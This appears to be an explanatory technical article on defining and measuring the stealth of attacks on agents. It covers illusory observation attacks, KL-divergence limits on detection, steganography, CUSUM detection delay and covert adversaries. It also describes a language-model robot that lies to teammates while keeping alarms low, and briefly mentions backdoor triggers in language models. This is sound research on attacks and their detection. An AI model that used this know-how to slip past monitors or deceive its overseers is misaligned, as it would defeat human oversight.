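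Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The result applies only to a defender who has already collected examples of triggered inputs, and it concerns the difficulty of reconstructing that rule, not of detecting a backdoor.

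## Observations that follow the normal distribution

Some backdoors escape every efficient test of a model. Similarly, an attack on a running agent can escape every test of what the agent observes, if the false observations have the same probability distribution as real ones. An attack that achieves this, exactly or within a stated limit, has statistical stealth. ("Normal" here means "as without an attack" and has nothing to do with the bell curve.)

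This definition doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention attackers who replace a surveillance camera's feed with recorded footage. The footage may differ from the true picture in almost every pixel, but it looks like an ordinary empty corridor to a guard who can't see the real one.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, also called relative entropy. If *P* is the normal distribution of some data and *Q* is the distribution under attack, it is

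*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over every possible value *x*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2, it is the bit, which equals 0.693 nats.

Suppose a robot's sensor normally reads "clear" 90% of the time and "blocked" 10% of the time, and an attack changes these shares to 80% and 20%. A "blocked" reading is twice as likely under attack, so it is evidence of an attack. A "clear" reading is 1.125 times as likely without one, so it is weak evidence in the other direction. The logarithm of this ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is its average when there is no attack:

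0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037 nats

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, since *D*(*Q*‖*P*) is 0.044 nats here. If the attack made the sensor always read "clear", *D*(*P*‖*Q*) would be infinite, because a single "blocked" reading would prove that there was no attack. *D*(*Q*‖*P*) would be only 0.105 nats, because each "clear" reading would be weak evidence of an attack.

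### Hidden messages

The idea of defining stealth by KL divergence comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000; first presented in 1998) starts from a story about two prisoners planning an escape. A warden reads everything they send each other and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. For each message, the warden must decide whether it came from *P*, the distribution of ordinary messages, or *Q*, the distribution of messages with hidden content.

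Cachin calls a hiding method ε-secure if *D*(*P*‖*Q*) ≤ ε and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. Researchers still use these definitions, for example in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024).

The divergence limits what any detector can achieve. A detector reduces the data to a yes or a no, and processing data can never increase the divergence between two distributions. If α is the false alarm rate and β is the share of attacks that the detector misses, then

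α log[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/β] ≤ *D*(*P*‖*Q*)

For a detector with a 3% false alarm rate, this gives the following limits:

| Divergence, in nats | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 1 | 69% |

No detector can exceed these rates, however much computing power it has, and for some pairs of distributions even the best detector falls well short of them. The divergence has to cover all the data the detector uses. If a detector examines ten independent episodes, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences of the ten episodes.

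When the divergence is zero, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate α, so α and the miss rate β sum to 1. For example, a detector that flags 3% of normal episodes also flags 3% of attacked ones and misses the other 97%. Franzmeyer and colleagues remark that both error rates must be 1/2 when the divergence is zero, but this is true only of a detector that raises an alarm half the time.

Cachin warns that the definition depends on an accurate description of normal data. A message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) looks exactly like random bits. It would be perfectly secure if the prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but a warden would not allow them to. Similarly, if someone attacking a driving agent relies on a simulator to describe normal driving, observations that match the simulator perfectly could still look wrong to someone who knows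 real roads.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues apply this definition to agents that make a series of decisions. An ε-illusory attack tries to lower the victim's return while keeping the KL divergence between normal and attacked trajectories at or below ε. A trajectory here is the sequence of observations that the victim receives and actions that it chooses:

*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, …

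It includes neither the true states nor the rewards. A perfect illusory attack changes what really happens but keeps this divergence at zero.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the first observation, of each action given what the victim has seen, and of each new observation given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The attack does not change the victim's policy, so the action terms are the same with and without an attack and cancel, leaving only the observation terms in the divergence. The actions still matter because each new observation has to fit what the victim has just done. Recorded footage fails this requirement if the guard can turn the camera, because the picture will not move when the camera does.

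According to Franzmeyer and colleagues, a victim can try to detect an attack by checking that every observation is a possible state, that each observation follows from the previous observation and action with the right probability, and that older observations give no further help in predicting the next one. The last check is the hardest because it can take a great deal of data, but it is necessary. Suppose a fair coin decides what the victim sees, and an attacker replaces every flip after the second with a copy of the flip two places earlier. Heads still follows heads half the time, so each pair of neighbouring flips looks fair, but anyone who looks at three flips together would soon notice the pattern.

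### A game with two starting states

A one-step game shows how an attack can do great damage at zero divergence. The game starts in the first state with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues report correspond to a reward of 2 for the right action in the first state, 1/2 for the right action in the second, and 0 for a wrong action. The victim sees the state and takes the right action, so its expected return is 1.

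The attacker can swap the states, showing the victim the second when the game is in the first, or the reverse. Four choices give these results, with the divergence calculated in the order *D*(*P*‖*Q*):

| Swaps in the first state | Swaps in the second state | Share of games in which the victim sees the first state | Divergence, in nats | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
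| Always | Half the time | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Always | Three quarters of the time | 1/2 | 0.057 | 1/12 |
| Always | Always | 2/3 | 0.231 | 0 |

Swapping every time removes the whole return but reverses how often the victim sees each state. The second row is a perfect illusory attack. The victim sees the first state in 1/3 of games, as it would without an attack, but earns only a sixth of its normal return. No perfect attack can reduce the return further here. The attacker must swap the first state at twice the rate of the second to keep these frequencies unchanged, and it already swaps the first state every time.

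Franzmeyer and colleagues give a divergence of about 0.11 for the attack that always swaps. Direct calculation gives (1/3) × log 2, or 0.231 nats, in either direction. This equals 0.33 bits, or 0.10 with base-10 logarithms, so a different unit does not explain the gap. Half of 0.231 is 0.116, which is close to the reported value, but the paper gives no reason to halve it. The error does not affect the perfect attack, whose divergence is zero in any unit.

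Even a divergence of 0.231 is hard to detect from a single game. The best detector with a 3% false alarm rate would flag 9% of the games in which the first state appears, and therefore only 6% of attacked games. After a hundred games, the first state would have appeared about 67 times instead of 33, and the attack would be obvious.

The perfect attack produces three cases, each in a third of games: the true state is the first and the victim sees the second, the true state is the second and the victim sees the first, or the true state is the second and the victim sees it correctly. The attacker couples the true state with the state it shows. A coupling is a joint distribution that links two variables without changing the distribution of either. A theorem in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* states that a method of hiding messages is perfectly secure if and only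 if it comes from a coupling.

A victim can sometimes resist an attack it can't detect. If it knew the attacker's rule, it would know that whenever its screen shows the first state, the true state is the second. Its best policy would then be to do the opposite of what it sees, which would earn an expected 5/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove more generally that, for the victim, acting under a known attack is the same problem as acting in an environment where it can't see the true state. They add that this problem can be intractable when the attacker's choices depend on a long history.

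### Four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Pendulum, it swings a pendulum up and balances it. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, it controls the joints of a running or hopping robot.

The perfect attack exploits the random starting position, whose distribution is symmetric in all four tasks. If the pole starts out leaning slightly to the left, the attacker shows the victim a pole leaning equally far to the right. The attacker then runs its own copy of the simulator from this false position, using the victim's actions. The victim sees a pole that responds correctly to every move, while the real pole falls over. Each false starting position is as likely as the true one, and each later observation follows the correct dynamics, so the divergence is zero for an episode of any length.

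A perfect attack is impossible in some environments. If a task always starts in the same state and has no randomness, the victim's actions determine exactly what it should see next, so any altered observation looks abnormal.

The other attack is trained to choose false observations within a perturbation budget of 0.2 on a normalised scale. It is rewarded for reducing the victim's reward and penalised for unlikely observations. The penalty is the squared distance between the false observation and the one that the simulator predicts from the previous false observation and the victim's action. The KL divergence would be the ideal penalty, but estimating it takes too much data. By the paper's formula, halving the estimation error takes about 2.4 times as many samples when there is one observed quantity, and about 38 times as many when there are 17, as in HalfCheetah.

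This substitute is partly justified. If unattacked observations follow a bell curve around the prediction with fixed standard deviation σ, and an attack shifts the centre of the curve by *d*, the divergence at that step is *d*²/(2σ²), which is proportional to the squared distance. But the standard versions of these four simulators have no randomness after the starting state, so only one next observation is possible. An observer who knows the exact dynamics can treat any deviation from it as proof of an attack, and the divergence is infinite even when the squared distance is tiny. The trained attack can therefore hide only from an observer whose model of the dynamics is imperfect.

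The detector in the experiments was such an observer. It had learned to predict normal observations, gave every step an anomaly score, and combined the scores with a standard rule called CUSUM. Franzmeyer and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged about 3% of normal episodes. They compared their attacks with SA-MDP, which trains an attacker only to lower the return within the same budget of 0.2.

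The scores below are each attack's fall in return as a percentage of the fall under SA-MDP, the most harmful attack in every task, so damage is comparable across tasks. The last column multiplies each score by the share of episodes that the detector did not flag, which assumes that an alarm prevents all the damage.

| Task (normal return) | Attack | Return | Episodes flagged | Score | Score after detection |
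|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (−189) | SA-MDP | −1,387 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Trained illusory | −980 | 3.6% | 66% | 64% |
| | Perfect illusory | −1,205 | 3.0% | 85% | 82% |
| CartPole (500) | SA-MDP | 9 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Trained illusory | 11 | 3.7% | 100% | 96% |
| | Perfect illusory | 30 | 3.1% | 96% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah (2,595) | SA-MDP | −1,644 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Trained illusory | −241 | 0% | 67% | 67% |
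| | Perfect illusory | 6 | 2.9% | 61% | 59% |
| Hopper (958) | SA-MDP | −762 | 95.6% | 100% | 4% |
| | Trained illusory | −261 | 1.6% | 71% | 70% |
| | Perfect illusory | 679 | 3.1% | 16% | 16% |

On average, the score falls from 100% to 1% for SA-MDP, from 76% to 74% for the trained attack and from 64% to 63% for the perfect one. The paper's own averages before detection are 87%, 67% and 57%, on a different scale but in the same order. The adjustment favors the defender, because an alarm late in an episode may come after the damage is done.

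As the theory predicts, the detector flags the perfect attack in about 3% of episodes, the same as its false alarm rate. The attack does little harm in Hopper. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the robot's foot moves in much the same way whatever the agent observes. In Pendulum, the perfect attack does more damage than the trained attack, but only the trained attack has to stay within a budget.

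The 0% detection rate in HalfCheetah shows that the trained attack is *not* statistically undetectable. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. If the attacked observations had followed the normal distribution, the detector would have flagged about 30 of these 1,000 episodes. A developer could exploit this difference by also looking for episodes with unusually few anomalies. The experiments did not test a detector trained on examples of the attack, which might do much better, although such a detector could not help against the perfect attack.

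The older attacks were easy to detect even with small perturbations. When the budget was reduced to 0.05, the detector still flagged between 76% and 100% of SA-MDP episodes. The clearest case is MNP, another older attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the victim's action. In CartPole at this budget, MNP barely lowered the victim's score, which stayed at 485 out of 500, but the detector flagged 87% of the episodes because even small false movements of the cart violated the laws of motion.

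### The study with human viewers

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate-level students to judge short videos. The students first watched an introductory video of each task without an attack. They then watched 18 clips of Pendulum and 24 of CartPole, and marked any clip whose system seemed different from the one in the introduction. Each task had six clips without an attack and six for each kind of attack. The instructions did not mention attacks, so the students were not primed to look for them.

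| Clips | Pendulum, marked as different | CartPole, marked as different | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Trained illusory | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP | – | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The study gives good evidence that the illusory attack is much harder to see than the other two, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that people could not distinguish it from normal operation. The paper bases that conclusion on a non-significant difference rather than an equivalence test. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between illusory and normal clips would run from about −14 to +11 percentage points. Each student judged many clips, so the true interval is probably wider.

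Ten people judging six clips would give 60 judgements for each entry in a single task, but the reported percentages fit 54, or nine people. Each standard deviation is also almost exactly a third of its percentage. For SA-MDP in Pendulum, this gives 96.3 ± 32.1, which can't describe the uncertainty of a share that close to 100%.

The test conditions made the attack hard to notice. The CartPole clips had only ten frames, and the students marked about a third of the normal clips as different, so many students were probably unsure what normal motion looked like. For the Pendulum clips, the attack had an extra penalty on its largest deviation, so the students and the automated detector judged slightly different attacks. The study left out the perfect attack because it is, by definition, undetectable from the observations.

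### What the observer must not see

To carry out a perfect illusory attack, an attacker must control everything the victim observes and know exactly how the environment behaves. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attacker the simulator. An attacker targeting a real robot would have to model its motors, surroundings and sensor noise, and any error in that model would make the false observations differ from normal ones.

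The victim must also have no access to its true reward. In the game with two starting states, the victim never earns zero without an attack, but under the perfect attack it earns zero in two thirds of games. If the trajectory included the reward, the divergence would be infinite, and the first zero would reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim works out its reward from its own observations and actions, as the delivery robot with the falsified wheel sensor does. They add that real rewards often come too rarely or too late to be informative.

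The length of an episode can also reveal the attack. CartPole awards one point per step and stops when the real pole falls, so a return of 30 means the episode ended after about 30 steps, while the victim's observations still showed an upright pole. An observer who knew that episodes normally last 500 steps could detect the attack without examining the observations.

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend "reality feedback", a sensor that the attacker cannot alter. In CartPole, they trained agents to use one true reading under attack, and found that the pole's true position helped more than the cart's. Common methods for making policies more robust helped much less. Adding random noise to the observations lowered the trained attack's average score only from 67% to 59%, and training the victim against an attacker lowered it to 65%.

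### Closeness to a predicted image

Later work sometimes keeps the name of these attacks but changes the definition. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack of the same name on agents that act on camera or game images and keep an internal memory of earlier frames. The attack looks for a small set of pixel patterns that make the agent expect a low return, and blends them smoothly from frame to frame. The paper compares it with five earlier attacks, including one labelled "Illusory".

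In their version, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ for each frame *o* to minimise

−(expected value of the agent's action) + λ × distance(*o* + δ, *ô*)

where *ô* is a prediction of the clean frame and λ sets the weight of stealth. The distance can be the 2-norm or LPIPS. The first term is meant to make the agent choose worse actions, but as printed it has the wrong sign, since minimising it would favour *better* ones. The second term replaces the divergence between whole trajectories with closeness to one predicted image.

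The training method of Franzmeyer and colleagues also uses a distance to a prediction, but their prediction starts from the previous *false* observation. The observations shown to the victim can therefore move further and further from the truth as long as they stay consistent with each other. It is unclear from the formula in *CIVA* whether the prediction starts from the true frames or the false ones. If it starts from the true ones, the attack has to stay close to them, as in the older idea of a small perturbation.

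Wang, Zhu and colleagues allowed every attack to change each colour value by at most 24 of 255 levels. They did not use a detector or estimate the divergence between trajectories. They measured stealth by the SSIM between clean and attacked frames, and by how much the perturbation changes from one frame to the next, in brightness levels. Each result is an average over five episodes:

| Task | Attack | Fall in return | SSIM | Frame-to-frame change |
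|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | "Illusory" | 16.5% | 0.445 | 10.97 |
| | CIVA | 26.1% | 0.710 | 0.65 |
| Pong | "Illusory" | 23.8% | 0.599 | 9.57 |
| | CIVA | 85.7% | 0.566 | 0.39 |
| Crafter, a survival game | "Illusory" | 19.8% | 0.495 | 19.99 |
| | CIVA | 29.7% | 0.970 | 0.27 |

CIVA does more damage in all three tasks and flickers far less, though its SSIM in Pong is slightly lower. These results don't show which attack is harder to detect statistically, because SSIM and the flicker measure both depend on the clean frame, which the victim never sees. A perfect illusory attack on a video of CartPole would show an upright pole while the real one lay flat. It could score badly on both measures, yet no test of the video frames would detect it.

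The limit of 24 levels also rules out most attacks of that kind. In Pong, the ball is a bright patch on a darker background, so showing it elsewhere would change some pixels by far more than 24 levels. An attacker who stays within the limit can only add faint patterns to the true picture. If the game always draws its background in one fixed colour, a frame with even a slightly different background never occurs in normal play. The perturbation is then small by every norm, but the KL divergence of the perturbed frames from normal play is infinite.

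## How long an attack takes to detect

An attack that leaves even slight evidence at every step becomes obvious to an observer who watches for long enough and adds the evidence up. Researchers can therefore define stealth by how long an attack runs before it sets off an alarm. The observer is an automated detector that compares what happens at each step with how the environment normally behaves. The delay depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, because a detector that may raise more of them can catch attacks sooner.

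### Why a distance budget does not determine the delay

Russo and Proutiere developed this definition for attacks that change a victim's actions. They argue that limiting the distance between the chosen action and the altered one does not guarantee stealth.

How long an attack takes to detect depends on the detector. Suppose waves push a ship off course by about five degrees at each step, and an attacker adds one degree to every steering command. A detector that checks each step separately would hardly ever flag the extra degree, but one that adds up the errors would detect it within a few hundred steps.

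The other reason is that the delay depends on the environment's dynamics. Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor, and an attacker swaps the two commands. The distance between the commands is the same whatever the floor is like. On a dry floor, where commands always work, a detector can tell that something is wrong after the first swap. On a wet floor, where the robot slips and goes the wrong way a fifth of the time, one wrong move could be a slip, so it isn't enough to reveal the attack. On ice, where either command sends the robot left or right with equal probability, no detector can find the swaps.

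The swaps on ice also do no harm. Russo and Proutiere prove that the victim's loss of return is at most a constant times the largest change that swapping an action can make to the next-state probabilities. To do damage, this attacker therefore has to change those probabilities, and the victim observes the resulting states.

### The CUSUM rule

The branch of statistics that studies such delays is quickest change detection. Data follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another one afterwards, and a detector must raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control chart compares each new measurement with fixed limits and ignores all earlier ones, which makes it simple but slow to find small changes. Page's cumulative sum rule, or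 CUSUM, also uses the past:

1. Start with a score *W* of zero.
2. For each new reading *x*, calculate log[*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)], where *P* is the normal distribution of readings and *Q* the distribution under attack.
3. Add this number to *W*. If the result is negative, set *W* back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*.

Consider again the sensor that normally reads "blocked" 10% of the time, and 20% of the time under attack. Each "blocked" reading adds log(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, and each "clear" reading subtracts 0.118. Five readings might give this:

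| Reading | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | −0.118 | 0 |
| Blocked | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| Clear | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| Blocked | +0.693 | 1.269 |
| Blocked | +0.693 | 1.962 |

With a threshold of 6, an alarm requires at least nine "blocked" readings. A Shewhart chart is useless for this sensor because it can raise an alarm either at every "blocked" reading, which produces a false alarm about every ten steps, or at none of them.

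Without an attack, the sum falls by an average of 0.037 per reading, and under attack it rises by an average of 0.044. These averages are the two KL divergences between the distributions, one in each direction. The reset in step 3 matters because an attack can start at any time. Without the reset, the sum would be about −37 after 1,000 normal readings, and an attack would have to run for more than 800 readings to bring it back to zero.

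### The information rate

The consistency test for bandit rewards keeps the chance of a false alarm below a fixed level for the whole game. A CUSUM detector that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so its users instead set the average time between false alarms, *T*. They usually measure detection delay by a criterion that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971, which is the average delay for the worst combination of attack start time and earlier observations. For CUSUM, the worst case is an attack that starts when the score is at zero.

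*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first worst-case theory of change detection. As false alarms become rarer, the shortest delay that any detector can achieve approaches

delay ≈ log *T* / *I*

and CUSUM achieves it. *I* is the information rate, the average evidence in nats that each step under attack gives the detector.

If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, an attack with an information rate of 0.21 nats per step takes about 44 steps to detect (the logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.21, divided by 0.21), and one with a rate of 0.56 takes about 16. Halving the information rate doubles the delay, but making false alarms 100 times rarer, at one per million steps, only raises the 44 steps to about 66.

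Russo and Proutiere call an attack ε-stealthy if its information rate is at most ε. When the attacker changes actions, the rate is

*I* = average of *D*(*P*_attack(·|*s*,*a*) ‖ *P*(·|*s*,*a*))

where *s* is the state, *a* is the action that the victim chose, and the average covers the states and actions that occur under attack. The divergence compares where the environment goes next with where it should have gone after that action. For the robot whose commands the attacker always swaps, the rate is infinite on the dry floor, 0.83 nats on the wet floor and zero on ice. The formula gives a delay of about 11 steps on the wet floor.

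If the victim can also observe real rewards that depend on the altered action, a second divergence term for the rewards adds to the rate and shortens the delay. Russo and Proutiere note that the rewards must then be random for the attack to stay hidden. If each action always earned the same reward, a single wrong reward would expose the attack.

An ε-stealthy attack with a positive information rate can still be detected, though slowly. Whether 44 steps is long enough depends on how long the attack has to last. The rate is a long-run average, and Russo and Proutiere assume that the system settles into a stable pattern, so the rate is a poor guide to an attack that does all its damage in the first few steps.

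### How noise hides an attack

As with the illusory attacks, shifting a bell curve with standard deviation σ by *d* gives *d*²/(2σ²) nats per step, or an infinite rate if there is no noise. Halving the shift or doubling σ therefore quadruples the delay.

Veeravalli and Banerjee show how much a detector gains by adding up evidence. In their example, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. The change is not visible in a plot of the signal, but a rule related to CUSUM detects it about 500 steps later.

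For a shift this small, the formula log *T* / *I* is badly wrong. It gives a delay of 1,842 steps at one false alarm per 10,000 steps, because it describes what happens to a fixed attack as false alarms become extremely rare. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows *T* and makes the change smaller as *T* grows. They prove that two older approximations become exact for such an attacker:

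*T* ≈ (eʰ − *h* − 1) / *D*(*P*‖*Q*)

delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + *h* − 1) / *D*(*Q*‖*P*)

The first equation gives the threshold *h* for a chosen *T*, and the second turns that threshold into a delay. With *T* = 10,000, they give these results for a constant shift in a bell curve:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Information rate, in nats | Delay by log *T* / *I* | Delay by the finer formulas | Shift × finer delay |
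|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 0.00045 | 20,467 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,207 | 5,637 | 56 |

In the last row, the detector takes an average of 5,637 steps to raise an alarm under attack and 10,000 steps without one, so an alarm is only weak evidence of an attack. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to the average time between false alarms, *T*. If the data follow a bell curve, the attacker can achieve this by making the shift proportional to 1/√*T*. A shift of 0.01 equals 1/√*T* when *T* is 10,000.

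The last column estimates the total damage before detection, assuming the harm at each step is proportional to the shift. The damage is greatest at a shift of about 0.03, because a much larger shift is detected too soon and a much smaller one does too little harm at each step. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) finds the same scaling for a signal that changes continuously, with the greatest damage when the shift is proportional to 1/√*T*. If harm instead grew with the square of the shift, the largest shift in the table would do the most damage.

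These delays are for a detector that knows exactly what the attack does to the data, since CUSUM needs *Q*. A detector that has to guess *Q* would usually take longer.

### An attack on a shop's orders

Russo and Proutiere tested their definition on a simulated shop that orders stock each day. The shop can hold 35 items, and daily demand varies randomly around an average of six. The attacker changes the order the shop has placed, and the shop sees only the next day's stock level. Random demand acts as noise, since low stock could mean either a small delivery or a busy day.

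They compared three attacks, with settings that gave each a similar effect on the shop's earnings:

- A budgeted attack changes each order by at most three items.
- A penalised attack always makes the same change in the same situation, and pays a penalty for the evidence it leaves.
- A randomised attack chooses its changes partly by chance, with a limit of 0.21 nats per day.

The CUSUM detector took roughly three times as long to detect the randomised attack as the budgeted one. If the delay is inversely proportional to the information rate, the budgeted attack provided information at about 0.6 nats per day. The penalised attack's rate was about 0.56 nats per day, so under the same assumption it would take about 16 days to detect, and the randomised attack about 44.

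Russo and Proutiere also restricted the budgeted attack's choice of orders so that its information rate could not become infinite. A distance budget alone would not ensure this, because an attacker could stay within three items of the shop's order and still produce a stock level that the real order could never have led to. Such a stock level would prove the attack in one day.

The figure of 44 days is approximate because Russo and Proutiere applied the limit of 0.21 to a substitute for the information rate, which is hard to optimise directly. The substitute is an upper bound on the rate, which makes it conservative, but it also gives more weight to early days, which made it smaller than the long-run bound in their tests.

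The CUSUM detector was built with exact knowledge of how each attack worked, which a real shop would not have. Russo and Proutiere therefore also ran a detector that estimates the attack's effect from recent data. Because the start of the attack is unknown, it keeps 38 estimates, based on the last 5 days, the last 10, and so on up to 190. The randomised attack was again the hardest of the three to detect.

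### Why random attacks take longer to detect

The penalised attack had a long-run information rate of about 0.56 when the penalty was below a certain level, and zero when it was above that level. An attacker who randomises when to attack can reach any rate in between by adjusting the probability of attacking, and so can do as much damage as the limit allows.

Randomness also makes each altered step weaker evidence. Suppose the attacker swaps a fifth of the robot's commands on the wet floor. If it swaps every command in a part of the corridor where the robot spends a fifth of its time, each swapped step gives the detector 0.83 nats and the other steps give none, for an average of 0.17 nats per step. If it instead swaps each command with probability 1/5 throughout the corridor, a command to go left works 68% of the time instead of 80%, and the average is only 0.04 nats per step. The number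 of swaps is the same, but by the simple formula the delay rises from about 55 steps to 231, because the robot's location no longer shows which steps were swapped.

Russo and Proutiere prove a similar result for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise. They score an attack by the evidence it leaves minus a weight times the disturbance it causes, and show that the best attack drawn from a bell curve always scores better than the best deterministic one. With a noise level of 1, for example, a constant shift of 0.5 has an information rate of 0.125 nats. A random shift with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds the same average squared disturbance but has a rate of only 0.013 nats. If the weight on disturbance is too high, however, the attack makes the system unstable and is no longer stealthy.

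### Stealth in control engineering

Control engineers had defined stealth by an information rate some years earlier. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) studies a controller that sends commands to a machine over a network and receives noisy measurements back. An attacker replaces the commands, and the controller can run any detector on the measurements.

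Earlier work had settled the case without noise. There, an attack is undetectable only if it confines itself to the system's "zero dynamics", which are internal movements that never reach the sensors. If a sensor measures the total amount of water in two connected tanks, for example, an attacker can pump water from one to the other without changing the reading. Noise gives the attacker a second way to hide, because the detector has to tolerate some deviation. Most researchers had studied this case one detector at a time, and Bai and colleagues wanted a definition that covers every detector. They give two levels:

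- An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector ever has a detection rate above its false alarm rate.
- An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every detector whose chance of missing the attack stays below a fixed level, the false alarm rate falls no faster than e^(−ε*k*) as the number of steps *k* grows.

Bai and colleagues prove that an attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the KL divergence between attacked and normal measurements is zero. An ε-stealthy attack must have a long-run divergence of at most ε per step, and this is also sufficient if the attacked measurements settle into a stable statistical pattern. With ε = 0.05, the best detector's false alarm rate could fall to roughly e⁻⁵ (0.7%) after 100 steps and e⁻¹⁰ (0.005%) after 200. Russo and Proutiere derive the same kind of quantity for a detector that has to find an attack starting at an unknown time, while the detector of Bai and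 colleagues compares an attack from the first step with no attack at all.

The controller uses a Kalman filter to predict each measurement before it arrives. Without an attack, its prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Bai and colleagues show that an attack can leave evidence by changing the distribution of individual errors or by making each error partly predictable from earlier ones. A detector that checks only the size of the errors would miss the second kind of evidence.

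They also calculate how much damage a given ε allows, measured by how badly the controller predicts the machine's behaviour. With one sensor, the attacker can multiply the average squared prediction error by at most *x*, where

*x* = 1 + 2ε + log *x*

For ε = 0 the only solution is *x* = 1, so a strictly stealthy attack does no damage by this measure. The error can rise by 21% for ε = 0.01 and by 77% for ε = 0.1. Damage grows fastest when ε is close to zero, so an attacker gains a lot by relaxing perfect stealth slightly.

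A perfect illusory attack can ruin an agent's performance with zero divergence because it falsifies what the agent observes. The attacker in this model, by contrast, changes only the commands, so the measurements still reflect what the machine does. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) continues this line of work with attackers who adapt to the system's behavior and account for the evidence they leave in the prediction errors.

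### Counting extra alarms

All these definitions assume that the detector examines everything it receives. The robot teams of *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* map a region together, and their detectors can test a record only if a neighbour pays to measure the same cell again. This is why the paper limits the expected number of extra alarms instead of the KL divergence. For false records on cells that no other robot has measured yet, this number is the sum of

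*q* × *g*

where *q* is the probability that an honest neighbour measures the cell again, and *g* is how much the lie raises the chance of an alarm at that check. The detector in the experiments flags 5% of honest records that it checks and almost every very large lie, so *g* is about 0.95 for such a lie. If neighbours check one record in ten, each large lie adds 0.095 expected alarms, and an allowance of one extra alarm covers ten of them. A lie that nobody will check costs nothing.

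The two approaches also differ in how they treat the size of a lie. When a neighbour checks a record, a lie 25 times as large as the sensor's noise gives about 156 nats of evidence, as much as the penalised attack on the shop gives in nine months. The evidence grows with the square of the lie's size. But one check can raise only one alarm of this kind, so a huge lie raises hardly more alarms on average than a moderately large one. In the paper's analysis, the most damaging stealthy attack therefore consists of a few huge lies when the probability of a check is below about 0.89, and of many small lies hidden in the noise when it is higher.

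A second detector uses a version of CUSUM to add up disagreements with each neighbour, and the definition applies the same limit to its alarms. Against a team run by a language model, an attack designed for a limit of 0.5 extra alarms caused an average of 0.6 from the single-check detector and 0.8 from CUSUM, so it was not stealthy by this definition. This was partly because two neighbours sometimes checked the same lie. When a language model ran the attack, it caused 10 to 12 extra alarms per episode from the single-check detector alone, even though its instructions stated the limit and how many alarms it had already caused. The attacker used the same small model as the honest robots, Qwen3-8B, with different instructions, so a stronger model might stay closer to the limit.

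The honest robots were also unpredictable, making between 1 and 13 checks per episode with identical instructions, so the same lies could cause very different numbers of alarms. The definition averages over this variation. An attack that causes ten extra alarms in one episode out of ten and none in the others has the same expected number as one that causes one extra alarm in every episode. But an operator who shuts the team down at the first extra alarm would stop the second attack far more often.

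Counting alarms also measures stealth only against the two detectors in the model. The attacker's large lies always recorded the lowest or highest possible value, so a detector that looked for too many extreme values could have found them without remeasuring anything. The language-model robots did not use this clue. They checked 68% of the large lies and 62% of the honest records, a difference that could be due to chance. An attack can therefore meet the extra-alarms definition and still fail the test of Bai and colleagues, which allows the observer to use any detector.

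## Which definitions imply which

Limiting the KL divergence between normal and attacked data limits how well anyone with only those data can detect the attack, so statistical stealth covers more observers than any other definition. Most other implications one might expect between the definitions fail, as small examples show.

### From divergence to detection rates

Let *D* be the divergence, in nats, between everything the observer sees with and without an attack. For every detector,

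detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ √(*D*/2)

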